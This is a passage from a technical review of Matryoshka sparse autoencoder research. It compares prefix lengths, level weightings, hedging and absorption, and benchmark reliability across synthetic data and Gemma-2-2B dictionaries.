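SynthSAEBench is much closer to the scale of a real dictionary. Its data have 16,384 features in a 768-dimensional space, so the features overlap, and the average input contains 34 of them. The benchmark arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, where each parent has four children, at most one of which can be present at a time. The children's activations grow with the parent's, and random correlations link features across the trees. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend autoencoders with only 4,096 latents, because a language model almost certainly has more features than any dictionary trained on it. Hedging should therefore affect every design on this benchmark.

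Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five autoencoder designs on 200 million inputs each, with L0 from 15 to 45 and five seeds per setting. The Matryoshka autoencoders used BatchTopK and prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. They scored the latents by their average cosine similarity to the features after one-to-one matching, as in the Ordered SAE experiments, and by F1 score. The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature and combines the share of the latent's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects.

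The Matryoshka autoencoders had the highest scores on both measures, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, although their reconstructions explained less variance. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally well. Matching pursuit autoencoders choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what is still unexplained. They had the best reconstruction but poor latents, so ranking the designs by reconstruction error alone would have given nearly the reverse of their order by latent quality. As features overlapped more, the matching pursuit autoencoders explained more variance but their latents got worse, so part of their advantage in reconstruction came from fitting the overlap between unrelated features.

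An F1 of 0.88 is still well below what is achievable on this data. Logistic regression probes, simple classifiers trained with the correct labels, reached an average of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. At higher L0, the autoencoders detected more of a feature's occurrences but also produced more false alarms, and no setting avoided both kinds of error.

Matryoshka autoencoders mostly kept their lead when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the strength of the correlations, the feature frequencies and the depth of the trees. One exception was when the size of each feature's activations varied widely, and the plain L1 autoencoder best matched the true directions. The benchmark also suits nested training in some respects. Its first prefix has exactly as many latents as there are trees, even in the test with deeper trees. A parent is always at least as frequent as its children, and the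 features' average activations lie between 4 and 5, so a rare child hardly ever activates much more strongly than its parent. The theory predicts that a nested loss would favour absorption in that case.

### An auxiliary loss for each prefix

At low L0, the Matryoshka autoencoders lost much of their lead on SynthSAEBench, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trace the drop to dead latents. The usual auxiliary loss gives early latents a poor signal, since it trains them on the small error of the full dictionary. Their alternative gives each level its own auxiliary term:

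$$\mathcal{L}_{aux,i} = s_i\,\lVert (x - \hat{x}_i) - \hat{e}_i \rVert^2, \qquad s_i = \min\!\left(\frac{n_i}{k_{aux}},\, 1\right)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of dead latents in block $i$, and $\hat{e}_i$ is a reconstruction from at most $k_{aux}$ of them, chosen by activation. The residual $x - \hat{x}_i$ is treated as a constant, so the term does not change the live latents. The factor $s_i$ weakens the term when few latents in the block are dead. Since $k_{aux}$ is half the input dimension, or 384, $s_i$ cannot exceed a third in the first block, which has only 128 latents.

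This loss left fewer dead latents and gave better scores than the usual one, with the largest difference at low L0. Many of the remaining "dead" latents still fired occasionally, but too rarely for the detection window to count them as alive. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this as a sign that training had settled into a poor local minimum. The improvement is specific to nested training, so part of the measured gap between designs depends on how carefully each one was tuned.

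### Board games

A language model trained only on chess games has to track the board, and the true position is available for every move, so researchers can test for known features without inventing them. Bussmann and colleagues tested Matryoshka autoencoders on such a model, ChessGPT, by checking how well the latents reconstructed the board and how closely individual latents matched a predefined list of board features. Matryoshka autoencoders did about as well as the ordinary designs up to an L0 of about 150, and slightly worse above that. They suggest that the model's small, 512-number activation vector may partly explain the decline, because 150 active latents is a large share of its capacity. That doesn't explain why the method showed no gain at low L0, where it had sharply reduced absorption on Gemma-2-2B.

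## Choosing the prefix lengths: comparisons on language models

Comparisons between prefix lengths on language models rely on indirect tests. Bussmann and colleagues ran the fullest set, training a main series of dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B and then varying the prefixes in shorter runs.

### The main run on Gemma-2-2B

The main dictionaries reconstruct the activation vectors at layer 12 of the model. Each has 65,536 latents and five fixed prefixes, and uses BatchTopK. Bussmann and colleagues trained one dictionary for each of five L0 targets (20, 40, 80, 160 and 320) on 500 million tokens from The Pile, a large public text collection. They compared these with six other designs from *SAEBench* (2025), a collection by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues of baseline dictionaries and tests that measure more than sparsity and reconstruction. The nested dictionaries and the baselines were trained with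 the same settings on the same data in the same order. All the tests used the full dictionary, not a prefix.

At an L0 of 40, the results for the nested dictionary and plain BatchTopK were:

| Measure | Matryoshka, five levels | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |

The absorption test treats the first letter of a token as the general feature. A simple classifier trained on the model's raw activations identifies the tokens on which the model represents that letter. The absorption rate is the share of those tokens on which the letter's latent is off and a latent for the specific token supplies the letter instead. The last row measures splitting as the number of latents a classifier needs before adding another no longer improves its detection of the letter.

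The lower variance explained is expected, because absorption reduces the number of active latents needed. Nabeshima found a similar drop in reconstruction quality with random prefixes on the TinyStories model, where a nested dictionary often reconstructed about as well as an ordinary one 40% of its size.

Downstream loss measures how well the language model predicts the next token when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its activations. On this measure the nested dictionaries were comparable to the baselines at larger L0, although they explained slightly less variance than BatchTopK throughout. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the nested dictionaries' latents may capture the model's internal representations better. A more cautious reading is that the lost variance matters little for the model's predictions.

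A prefix can be used as a small dictionary, but it reconstructs less accurately than a dictionary trained only for that size. Bussmann and colleagues took a separate dictionary of 36,864 latents, with prefix lengths that double from 2,304, and compared each prefix with a BatchTopK dictionary of the same size and L0. The BatchTopK dictionaries explained more variance, and the gap in downstream loss narrowed as the prefixes grew longer.

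Four other tests appear in the comparisons of prefix lengths below:

- **Sparse probing** picks the latent most relevant to a yes/no question, such as whether a text is about a nurse, and trains a classifier on that latent alone. The nested dictionaries beat BatchTopK at every L0 and beat all the designs at low L0.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts from a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which profession and gender always go together. It switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
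- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** switches off the latents for one class and checks that the classifier for that class gets worse while the classifiers for other classes do not.
- **Automated interpretability** has a language model describe 1,000 sampled latents and then predict from the descriptions where each latent will be active.

The nested dictionaries scored much higher than the other designs on SCR and TPP, and about the same as BatchTopK on automated interpretability. On almost all the tests, their scores improved or held steady as dictionary size grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while the other designs' scores often got worse.

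### How large a difference the tests can detect

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of the SAEBench tests. One check ran each test five times on a single Gemma Scope dictionary with 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. The spread of the scores gives the smallest gap that would be convincing between two dictionaries tested once each:

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable gap |
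|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, ten latents switched off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents switched off | 0.094 | 0.083 |

These figures cover only the noise in the tests. Training the same design again from a different random start adds more variation.

SCR and TPP have worse problems than noise. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell during training, as if an untrained dictionary were better than a trained one. On SynthSAEBench data with ten latents switched off, 11 of 35 trained dictionaries scored higher than a perfect one on SCR, and TPP scores had almost no correlation with how closely the latents matched the true features. Chanin recommends against using either test, so the wide lead of the nested dictionaries on both is weak evidence.

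Sparse probing and automated interpretability scores depend only on when a latent is active, so they cannot show whether its decoder direction contains parts of other features, as happens with hedging. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions among a dictionary's latents, both scores stayed almost exactly the same.

Chanin left the absorption test out of the audit because it measures one specific failure, not general quality. Its noise level is therefore unknown, but the gap between 0.05 and 0.49 is probably too large for noise to explain. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda had found a similar gap in their earlier work, with rates of about 0.03 and 0.29 for dictionaries of 36,864 latents at layer 8. The test's main limitation is that it covers only one family of general features, the first letters of words.

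### Fixed against random prefixes

Bussmann and colleagues chose fixed prefixes for the main run after comparing them with random ones in dictionaries of 16,384 latents, trained on 200 million tokens. Both versions used three, five or ten levels, and the random lengths came from a truncated Pareto distribution. Random prefixes scored about the same as fixed ones on most tests and slightly worse on SCR and sparse probing. They also note that random prefixes may complicate training on several GPUs, probably because the GPUs must adjust to block boundaries that change with every batch.

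The differences in scores are a weak reason to prefer fixed prefixes. SCR is one of the tests Chanin advises against. For a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents, Chanin's formula gives a smallest reliable gap of about 0.035 for SCR with ten latents switched off and 0.016 for sparse probing with one latent. Bussmann and colleagues call the drop on these tests "minor" and do not mention repeating the training runs. It is fair to say they found no clear difference.

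The comparison also could not detect the main expected advantage of random prefixes, a finer order among the latents. The tests either search the whole dictionary for the latents that best fit a concept or sample latents from it at random, so shuffling the dictionary would leave the scores unchanged apart from sampling noise. The comparison did not include ordered SAEs, which go further toward a fine order by giving every prefix length some weight.

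The random and fixed prefixes also differed in their typical lengths. If the draws had the exponent of 0.5 from the toy model and the fixed prefixes kept the proportions of the main dictionary, the shortest of five fixed prefixes would contain 512 latents, and only about one drawn prefix in 27 would be at least that long. The random version would put almost all its short-prefix training on a few hundred latents, while the fixed version would spread it over thousands. This difference could explain a gap in scores as easily as the moving boundaries could. Drawing random lengths close to the fixed ones would separate the two effects, but Bussmann and colleagues tested only the Pareto distribution.

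A further reservation is that Bussmann and colleagues tested random prefixes on a smaller dictionary than the 65,536-latent one they used for their other comparisons. They found that differences between designs became more pronounced at 65,536 latents, so a real difference would be harder to see at the smaller size.

### Three, five or ten levels

The comparison of level counts used 65,536 latents and 200 million tokens. Ten blocks that double in size, like those of the five-level dictionary, would have required a first block of only 64 latents, so Bussmann and colleagues gave the ten-level version a gentler progression in which each block is about 1.6 times as large as the one before. In latents, their three versions were:

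| Levels | Prefix lengths | Share of latents in the last block |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,192; 24,576; 65,536 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 2,048; 6,144; 14,336; 30,720; 65,536 | 53% |
| 10 | 384; 992; 1,956; 3,488; 5,916; 9,772; 15,896; 25,616; 41,044; 65,536 | 37% |

The three-level dictionary preserved the language model's predictions better than the five-level one, but had more absorption and a lower SCR score. The ten-level dictionary had slightly less absorption than the five-level one, but was much worse at preserving the model's predictions and scored much lower on automated interpretability. Bussmann and colleagues concluded that the exact number of levels is not critical and that five is a reasonable balance.

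These results fit the calculation that a prefix penalises absorption only if it ends between the general latent and the more specific one. If the general latent is at position 500 and the specific one is at position 5,000, no prefix ends between them in the three-level dictionary, one does in the five-level dictionary, and three do in the ten-level dictionary. Extra levels help less once at least one prefix ends between the two latents in most such pairs, which may be why going from five levels to ten reduced absorption only slightly.

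Reconstruction gets worse with more levels because more of the training loss measures reconstructions from shorter prefixes, which the final test doesn't use. When all levels have equal weight, the error of the full dictionary is one of three, five or ten terms in the loss.

The drop in automated interpretability is harder to explain. Hedging should be strongest in the shortest prefixes, but a random sample of 1,000 latents from the ten-level dictionary would include only about six from the first block, so the lower score must come mostly from later latents. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda had found that the later latents in their earlier dictionary also scored slightly lower than those of matched BatchTopK dictionaries. They suggested that later latents have to fit around what the earlier ones already add to the reconstruction, which could make them harder to describe, but warned that the differences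 might be noise.

Three further points limit what the comparison shows about the best number of levels:

- **The number and the spacing changed together.** The shortest prefix had 8,192 latents in one version, 2,048 in another and 384 in the third. The ten-level results could reflect the very short first prefixes instead of the number of levels. A ten-level dictionary whose shortest prefix has 2,048 latents would help to tell these apart.
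- **Training was short.** At 200 million tokens, the five-level dictionary trailed BatchTopK on downstream loss, and Bussmann and colleagues report that this gap disappears with longer training, larger L0 and larger dictionaries. The penalty for ten levels might shrink too.
- **The auxiliary loss did not suit short prefixes.** The ablations used the standard version, not the per-prefix one that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later tested, and a design with several short prefixes would probably gain most from that change.

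### The number of random prefixes

Chanin compared four Matryoshka designs that drew one, two, three and four inner prefix lengths, respectively, at random in every training step. Chanin trained each design from three random starts on 300 million tokens, again at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and scored ten snapshots from each run. Such repeated runs are rare, and they make it possible to separate the effect of the design from chance variation between runs.

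The design clearly accounted for more of the variation than chance would in only seven of the 34 scores. Four of the seven measure basic reconstruction. Two come from the most reliable test in the audit, a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. The last comes from RAVEL, which tests whether switching off latents can change one fact the model encodes about something, such as a city's country, without changing another, such as its language. On SCR with ten latents switched off and on ordinary sparse probing with one latent, a different one of the four designs scored best in each of the three random starts.

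The tests also gave different rankings. The average rank correlation between their scores was 0.44 among four deliberately different dictionaries and 0.08 among the four similar Matryoshka designs. Someone who trained each design once and picked the best one on a single test would mostly be picking at random.

The audit's result supports the conclusion that the exact number of levels isn't critical, at least for the qualities these tests can measure. It doesn't contradict the finding that three levels lead to more absorption than five, since the audit didn't measure absorption and compared a narrower range of designs. It also means that small differences in the ablations of Bussmann and colleagues, such as the slight disadvantage of random prefixes, need repeated runs before anyone relies on them.

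Nabeshima also made a rougher check on the TinyStories model, training with 100 random prefixes per batch instead of ten. The latents looked similar at a quick glance.

### Much shorter inner prefixes

The dictionaries released with *a bunch of matryoshka saes* shorten the first prefixes further, starting from 128 latents. Training used 750 million tokens. At an L0 of 40, the standard version explains 72.6% of the variance at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and between 72% and 92% across the 25 layers the post lists.

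The figure for layer 12 is higher than the 70% in the main run of Bussmann and colleagues, even though the dictionary is half the size and its first prefix is 16 times shorter. Very short inner prefixes therefore don't seem to ruin the reconstruction. But the comparison is loose, because the released dictionaries had 50% more training data and came from different code, and the post includes no ordinary dictionary trained in the same way. The hyperparameters were also largely not optimised, according to the post. Nobody has compared these prefixes, which grow fourfold at each step, with the doubling blocks under equal conditions.

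### Reusing a core of early latents

Researchers can control the contents of the short prefixes as well as their length. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add a small set of latents, called the core, to the start of every prefix. The loss has no reconstruction term for the core alone, so the shortest reconstruction uses the core and the first ordinary block.

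They found the core by training repeatedly on the activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 latents and a K of 320:

1. Train a Matryoshka dictionary.
2. Score each latent in the shortest reconstruction by its estimated effect on the language model's next-token loss. The estimate multiplies the latent's activation by the gradient of the loss along its decoder direction.
3. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score.
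4. Copy the encoder weights of those latents into a new dictionary, freeze them, reset everything else, and train again.

After seven rounds of 500 million tokens, 197 latents were in the selected set in both of the last two rounds. Martin-Linares and Ling used these as the core of new dictionaries with K from 20 to 640. A random core of the same size almost stopped activating during training, while the selected core stayed in use, so the procedure finds directions that help reconstruction.

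On SAEBench, the new dictionaries did better than ordinary Matryoshka dictionaries on absorption and RAVEL and about as well or better on several other tests. Automated interpretability fell sharply at the lowest L0. The main version exempts the core latents from the BatchTopK limit, so it has more active latents than its nominal K. In a control where the limit also covered the core, the overall trends were similar.

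The improvement on absorption suggests that a dictionary with five good prefix lengths can still gain from better early latents. But the method needs several billion tokens of training to find the core, and Martin-Linares and Ling do not report repeated runs of the final comparison. The gain on RAVEL is somewhat stronger evidence than the other gains, because one of RAVEL's scores was among the few in Chanin's audit that could distinguish similar dictionaries.

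### Re-sorting latents during training

Nabeshima's original method also directly reordered the latents at every batch, moving those with larger squared activations, weighted by the length of their decoder directions, towards the start of the dictionary. The aim was to always keep the latents that contributed most to the reconstruction in the short prefixes.

The theory partly supports this step, since re-sorting can swap two latents that gradient descent leaves stuck in the wrong order. However, re-sorting would also move a rare but strongly active child latent ahead of its parent, and the loss favours absorption in that order.

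Nabeshima first reported informal evidence that re-sorting helped, but was no longer confident after rechecking it. Without re-sorting, the dictionaries seemed to have a slightly better trade-off between error and L0. They recovered the toy model's features about as often, their latents looked reasonable at a quick glance, and the code was simpler. Nabeshima later recalled that re-sorting made early latents match those of small ordinary dictionaries less well, and middle latents match them better. Nabeshima still weakly preferred the re-sorted latents, but called that impression very preliminary.

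Bussmann, Leask and Nanda listed the effect of re-sorting on benchmark scores as an open question, and the ablations in the later joint paper do not test it. Their own dictionary of 36,864 latents had an absorption rate of about 0.03 without re-sorting, so the larger gradients that early latents receive from the summed loss were enough to keep absorption low.

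## Weighting the levels: comparisons on language models

The previous section compared prefix lengths with every level weighted equally. Adjusting the weights also moves a dictionary towards or away from the ordinary BatchTopK design, without changing any block boundary.

### What the weights add up to

A latent trains on the error of its own level and every later one, so a simple way to compare weighting schemes is to add up, for each block, the weights of all the levels that contain it. The table does this for five levels, with the weights scaled to sum to 1. The proportional row uses the block sizes of the main 65,536-latent dictionary.

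| Weighting | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Each weight 0.75 times the next | 1 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Proportional to block size | 1 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| All weight on the last level | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row is an ordinary autoencoder, in which every latent trains only on the error of the full dictionary.

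Adam scales every update by the recent size of the gradient, so these totals do not measure how fast each block learns. Halving the weight on the only error that trains the last block would barely affect that block. The mix of errors that trains each block matters more. For the first block, the error of the full dictionary has 20% of the weight in the top row, 33% in the second and 53% in the third.

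Two blocks' total weights differ by the combined weight of the levels that contain the earlier block but not the later one. Those levels penalise absorption between a parent in the earlier block and a child in the later one, but they also cause hedging. The first and second blocks differ by 0.2 with equal weights and by 0.03 with proportional ones.

The formulas from the earlier sections give rough estimates of this trade-off. In this example, a parent feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with its child on 10%, the parent latent is in the first block, and every level has an L1 penalty of 0.1. Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent latent, and the table gives the amount as a fraction of the latent's parent component. Absorption removes part of the parent latent's activation when the child is present.

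| Weighting | Child in block 2: hedging adds | Child in block 2: absorption removes | Child in block 5: hedging adds | Child in block 5: absorption removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Each weight 0.75 times the next | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Proportional to block size | 0.01 | all of it | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Giving the short prefixes less weight reduces hedging and increases absorption for both children. Absorption is the larger problem for the child in the next block, and hedging for the child in the last block, so no row is best for both. The dictionaries in the experiments below use BatchTopK, which, unlike an L1 penalty, does not reward small reductions in activation, so the absorption figures show only the direction of the effect.

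### Equal against proportional weights

Bussmann and colleagues tested the proportional scheme on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and 200 million training tokens. Each level's weight was the share of the dictionary that its prefix added to the previous one. For example, if three prefixes contained 25%, 50% and 100% of the latents, the weights would be 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

The proportional dictionaries had about the same downstream loss as BatchTopK, which was better than that of the equally weighted ones. They did worse than the equally weighted ones on absorption and spurious correlation removal (SCR). Chanin later audited these tests and advised against using SCR at all, so absorption is the main evidence against proportional weights. The absorption result is at least expected, since proportional weights leave so little pressure between neighbouring early blocks.

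Bussmann and colleagues concluded that equal weights are better. They argued that the one advantage of proportional weights was temporary, because the gap in downstream loss between equally weighted dictionaries and BatchTopK disappears with more training, a larger L0 and a larger dictionary. Equal weights would then still give better latents, with no real disadvantage.

The argument for equal weights depends on the training budget. In the main run, with 500 million tokens, the equally weighted dictionaries matched BatchTopK on downstream loss at the larger L0 values. But the ablation trained the proportional version on only 200 million tokens, so nobody knows whether its absorption would have improved or worsened with the longer run. The argument also covers only downstream loss, and the equally weighted dictionaries still trailed BatchTopK slightly in variance explained after the longer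 run. Someone with a small training budget, or who needs accurate reconstructions at low L0, has more reason to lower the early weights than the conclusion suggests.

### Measuring hedging in a language model

The argument for equal weights considers the absorption caused by small early weights but not the hedging caused by large ones. Chanin and colleagues, who identified hedging, argued that it occurs in the inner levels of a Matryoshka dictionary because each level acts as a very narrow autoencoder. To measure hedging in real dictionaries, they needed a method that does not require knowing the true features.

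Their measure, the hedging degree, relies on the fact that a latent should lose its share of another feature once that feature gets a latent of its own. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a dictionary of $L$ latents on 250 million tokens.
2. Make a copy and add $N$ new latents to it.
3. Train both versions on the same further 250 million tokens.
4. For each original latent $i$, take the difference $\delta_i$ between its decoder directions in the two versions, with all directions scaled to length 1.
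5. Measure how much of $\delta_i$ lies in the space that the new latents' decoder directions span, and subtract the amount that lies in the span of $N$ random directions.

The hedging degree is the average over the original latents:

$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert \mathrm{Proj}(\delta_i, W_{new})\rVert - \lVert \mathrm{Proj}(\delta_i, W_{rand})\rVert\Big)$$

The measure uses decoder directions because absorption does not change a parent latent's decoder. It uses random directions to remove chance overlap. With $N = 64$ and Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation vector, the span of random directions contains about a sixth of the length of any change.

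Chanin and colleagues applied the measure to ordinary dictionaries with between 128 and 65,536 latents. Hedging was far higher in the narrow dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, and none had zero hedging. BatchTopK dictionaries seemed to hedge more than L1 dictionaries, perhaps because an L1 penalty removes some of the mixing between positively correlated features. Layer and L0 made little difference, except that BatchTopK dictionaries hedged somewhat more at very low L0.

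They also added a single latent to an L1 dictionary of 8,192 latents. The new latent activated on links to CSS files, the style sheets of web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction was one for the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use mainly for such links. This is the parent-and-child pattern that hedging predicts, although it is only one example.

The measure has weaknesses that affect the trend with width. Adding 64 latents enlarges a 128-latent dictionary by 50%, but one with 65,536 latents by only about 0.1%. If each new latent corrects a few existing ones, the average over all latents falls as the dictionary grows, even if the existing latents remain just as mixed with features that still have no latent. The hedging degree therefore measures only the part of the mixing that 64 extra latents remove. It also rises with $N$ up to about 250, so its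 values are useful mainly for comparisons at the same $N$. The random control is probably also too lenient, since both new latents and ordinary training noise should favour the directions in which activations vary most.

Even so, a dramatic rise in hedging below 4,096 latents is a concern for a first prefix of 2,048 latents, and a greater one for a prefix of 128. A prefix should hedge less than a separate dictionary of the same size because the later levels counteract the mixing, but how much less depends on the weights on the levels.

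### Balancing hedging against absorption

Hedging and absorption push a parent latent's encoder in opposite directions, so Chanin and colleagues proposed choosing level weights that make the two effects cancel. Their balance Matryoshka autoencoder multiplies the error and any sparsity penalty of level $i$ by a coefficient $\beta_i$. The last coefficient stays at 1, which keeps the auxiliary term at the same strength relative to the full dictionary's error.

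The first test of this weighting used four orthogonal features of size 1. One was a parent, present on 25% of inputs, and the other three were its children, each present on 15% of the parent's inputs. The autoencoder had four latents and one inner level that contained only the first latent, so there was a single coefficient $\beta$ to choose. With $\beta = 0$, which is an ordinary autoencoder, absorption gave the parent latent's encoder negative child components. When only the inner level trained the parent latent, hedging made those components positive. At $\beta = 0.25$ these effects roughly cancelled, and the autoencoder learned the features almost perfectly.

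Training started from the correct solution and ran on 100 million samples. The experiment therefore shows how the loss changes a good dictionary, but not whether training from a random start would find one.

When the children had different frequencies (2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs), no single coefficient worked for all of them. The best value was about 0.17, which left some absorption of the rarest child and some hedging towards the most common one. The formulas from the earlier sections explain why. If a child is present on a share $q$ of the parent's inputs, hedging adds approximately

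$$\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}$$

of the child to the parent latent. Under an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$, absorption removes about $\lambda/(2\beta)$ from the parent latent's activation, and this amount does not depend on $q$. At $\beta = 0.17$, hedging adds about 0.003 for the rarest child, 0.04 for the middle one and 0.15 for the most common. An L1 penalty that balances the first experiment at 0.25 would remove about 0.05 for each of them, so the rarest child ends up absorbed and the most common one hedged, as in the trained autoencoder.

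Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate coefficient for each latent. By the same formulas, this would not be enough for a parent whose children differ in frequency, because one coefficient would still apply to all of its children. They also mention a finer alternative, balancing the effect of each later latent on each earlier one, but they tried neither.

The language model experiments used BatchTopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with K = 40, 500 million training tokens and prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768. The largest level had a coefficient of 1, and each smaller level's coefficient was that of the next larger level times a fixed multiplier, so a multiplier of 0.75 gives 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1. A multiplier of 0 gives an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder, and a multiplier of 1 gives the standard Matryoshka loss. For each multiplier,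 ten dictionaries were trained from different random seeds.

Besides the SAEBench tests, they built a probing test from sentences that linguists had labelled with parts of speech, to measure how well a single latent can detect, for example, determiners, plural nouns or personal pronouns. These concepts are more general than first letters, so they should appear in the shortest prefixes, where hedging and absorption do the most damage.

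A multiplier of about 0.75 did better than both 0 and 1 on feature splitting, sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), and it still scored well on absorption. SCR, however, improved at higher multipliers. Chanin and colleagues could not explain the difference between SCR and TPP, which should measure the same thing. The difference matters less because Chanin advises against both tests in a later audit.

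Only splitting and sparse probing still support 0.75. Ten seeds make this evidence firmer than most comparisons in this field. If the noise were similar to that in the audit, averaging ten runs would cut the smallest reliable gap on one-latent sparse probing from 0.035 to about 0.011. But sparse probing would not detect most of the damage that hedging does to decoder directions.

### Whether the two results conflict

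Bussmann and colleagues recommend equal weights, and Chanin and colleagues found a better alternative, but the two experiments tested different schemes. The blocks in Bussmann and colleagues' main dictionary double in size, apart from a slightly larger last one, so weights proportional to block size are almost the same as a multiplier of 0.5. That multiplier gives block totals of 1, 0.97, 0.90, 0.77 and 0.52, which match the proportional row in the first table to within about 0.01. Their ablation therefore compared multipliers of about 0.5 and 1 and did not test 0.75.

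The two groups' results mostly agree on the measures they both report. SCR was better with the heavier early weights in both experiments. Absorption was worse at about 0.5 in one experiment and still good at 0.75 in the other. The groups disagree about how to weigh these results against the tests where 0.75 did better, so they disagree less than their recommendations suggest.

The same multiplier also probably has different effects in the two dictionaries. In Chanin and colleagues' dictionary, each block is about four times larger than the one before, so weights proportional to block size would correspond to a multiplier of about 0.25. Its first prefix is 16 times shorter than the one in Bussmann and colleagues' main dictionary and probably hedges more, which would make a lower early weight more useful. A dictionary whose first prefix has 2,048 latents might do best with a multiplier closer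 to 1. Nobody has varied the weights and the prefix lengths together.

The auxiliary loss could also shift the best weights. Both experiments came before Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave each prefix its own auxiliary loss, which helped most at low L0. Gemma Scope 2, the largest public release, does not help settle the question because Google DeepMind did not publish its level weights.

### Changing the error instead of its weight

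It is not certain that the gain at 0.75 comes from less hedging. In an earlier write-up of this work, Chanin and colleagues attacked hedging by another route, which was to change the error itself. The usual loss squares the length of the residual, which makes a small tilt towards the child almost free on inputs that contain only the parent. Without squaring, that cost grows in proportion to the tilt. In the one-latent example from the theory section, the average unsquared error at a tilt of $\theta$ is

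$$0.3\sin\theta + 0.1\,(\cos\theta - \sin\theta)$$

for angles up to 45°. This rises as soon as $\theta$ leaves zero, so the true parent direction is now a minimum. The condition is that the parent occurs alone more often than with the child. If the child accompanies the parent more than half as often as the parent occurs alone, a second minimum appears at 45°, where the latent represents parent and child merged, and training could get stuck in it. Chanin and colleagues therefore began with the squared error and switched to the unsquared one partway through, which they called snap loss.

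Snap loss removed the hedging in the small examples, including a Matryoshka autoencoder with 20 features and prefixes of 3, 12 and 20 latents, where the standard loss had mixed child features into all three parent latents. Snap loss failed when the correlations were stronger, and when a parent feature never occurred without at least one of its 14 children.

Chanin and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 32,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, with five seeds each, at L0 values from 20 to 80. The Matryoshka dictionaries beat the ordinary ones on absorption, TPP and sparse probing, but the choice of error made no visible difference to the Matryoshka dictionaries' scores. The researchers concluded that hedging in real models is either too large for snap loss to fix or too small to notice. A third possibility is that the tests cannot detect it.

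If hedging is too small to notice, something else must explain the improvement at a multiplier of 0.75. One possible explanation is that the full dictionary, which all the tests use, gets a larger share of the training. Measuring the hedging degree of balanced dictionaries would help decide between this explanation and hedging, but Chanin and colleagues computed it only for ordinary ones.

### Stopping gradients between levels

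Blocking gradients is a more drastic control than changing the weights. In the stop-gradient variant of Bussmann and colleagues, each block trains only on the error of its own level. Adam largely cancels the overall scale of a gradient, so this is close to a multiplier of infinity, where a latent's own level outweighs all the later ones. Ordinary BatchTopK has the opposite extreme, a multiplier of 0.

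At 65,536 latents and 200 million tokens, this variant had lower absorption at low L0 but worse results on downstream loss, sparse probing and SCR. In theory, both results arise because, when only the short prefix trains the parent latent, the loss neither pushes that latent to switch off when the child is present nor limits its tilt towards the child. In the two-feature example, the tilt is 16.8°, compared with 9.2° when a second level of equal weight also trains the latent. On inputs that contain only the parent, the larger tilt leaves a squared error of 0.084 instead of 0.026, which later latents cannot remove because their activations are never negative.

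Nabeshima had also tried stopping the gradients from larger prefixes to smaller ones, and found that the later latents became much less interpretable. Only reducing these gradients seemed to cause the same problem, and Nabeshima did not know why. Hedging may be the cause. If the early latents write parts of many child features whenever they are active, the later latents have to use some of their capacity to correct those mistakes, and a latent that represents a correction is hard to interpret as a concept. Bussmann and colleagues did not pursue the variant, but they left open the possibility that better measures or a closer look at individual latents might reveal benefits that their tests missed.

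## Activation rate and generality by position in trained dictionaries

The nested loss rewards a dictionary for putting latents with a large mean squared activation first. This ordering alone does not show that early latents fire more often, that they represent more general concepts, or that another training run would put the same latents in the same positions. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the evidence on firing rates is by far the strongest.

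### Firing rates by block

The 36,864-latent dictionary that Bussmann and colleagues trained to study prefixes has five levels, with L0 values of 22, 25, 27, 29 and 32. Each increase is the number of active latents that a block adds, and dividing it by the block's size gives the average share of inputs on which a latent in that block is active.

| Block | Latents | Active per input | Average firing rate |
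|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,304 | 22 | 0.95% |
| 2 | 2,304 | 3 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 4,608 | 2 | 0.043% |
| 4 | 9,216 | 2 | 0.022% |
| 5 | 18,432 | 3 | 0.016% |

The first block holds a sixteenth of the latents and produces 69% of the activations. A typical latent there fires on about one input in 100, compared with one in 6,000 in the last block. The L0 values are rounded to whole numbers, so the rates for the later blocks are rough, and rounding could explain the difference between the last two. The plot of firing rate against position still shows distinct groups of latents, with consistently higher rates in the early groups.

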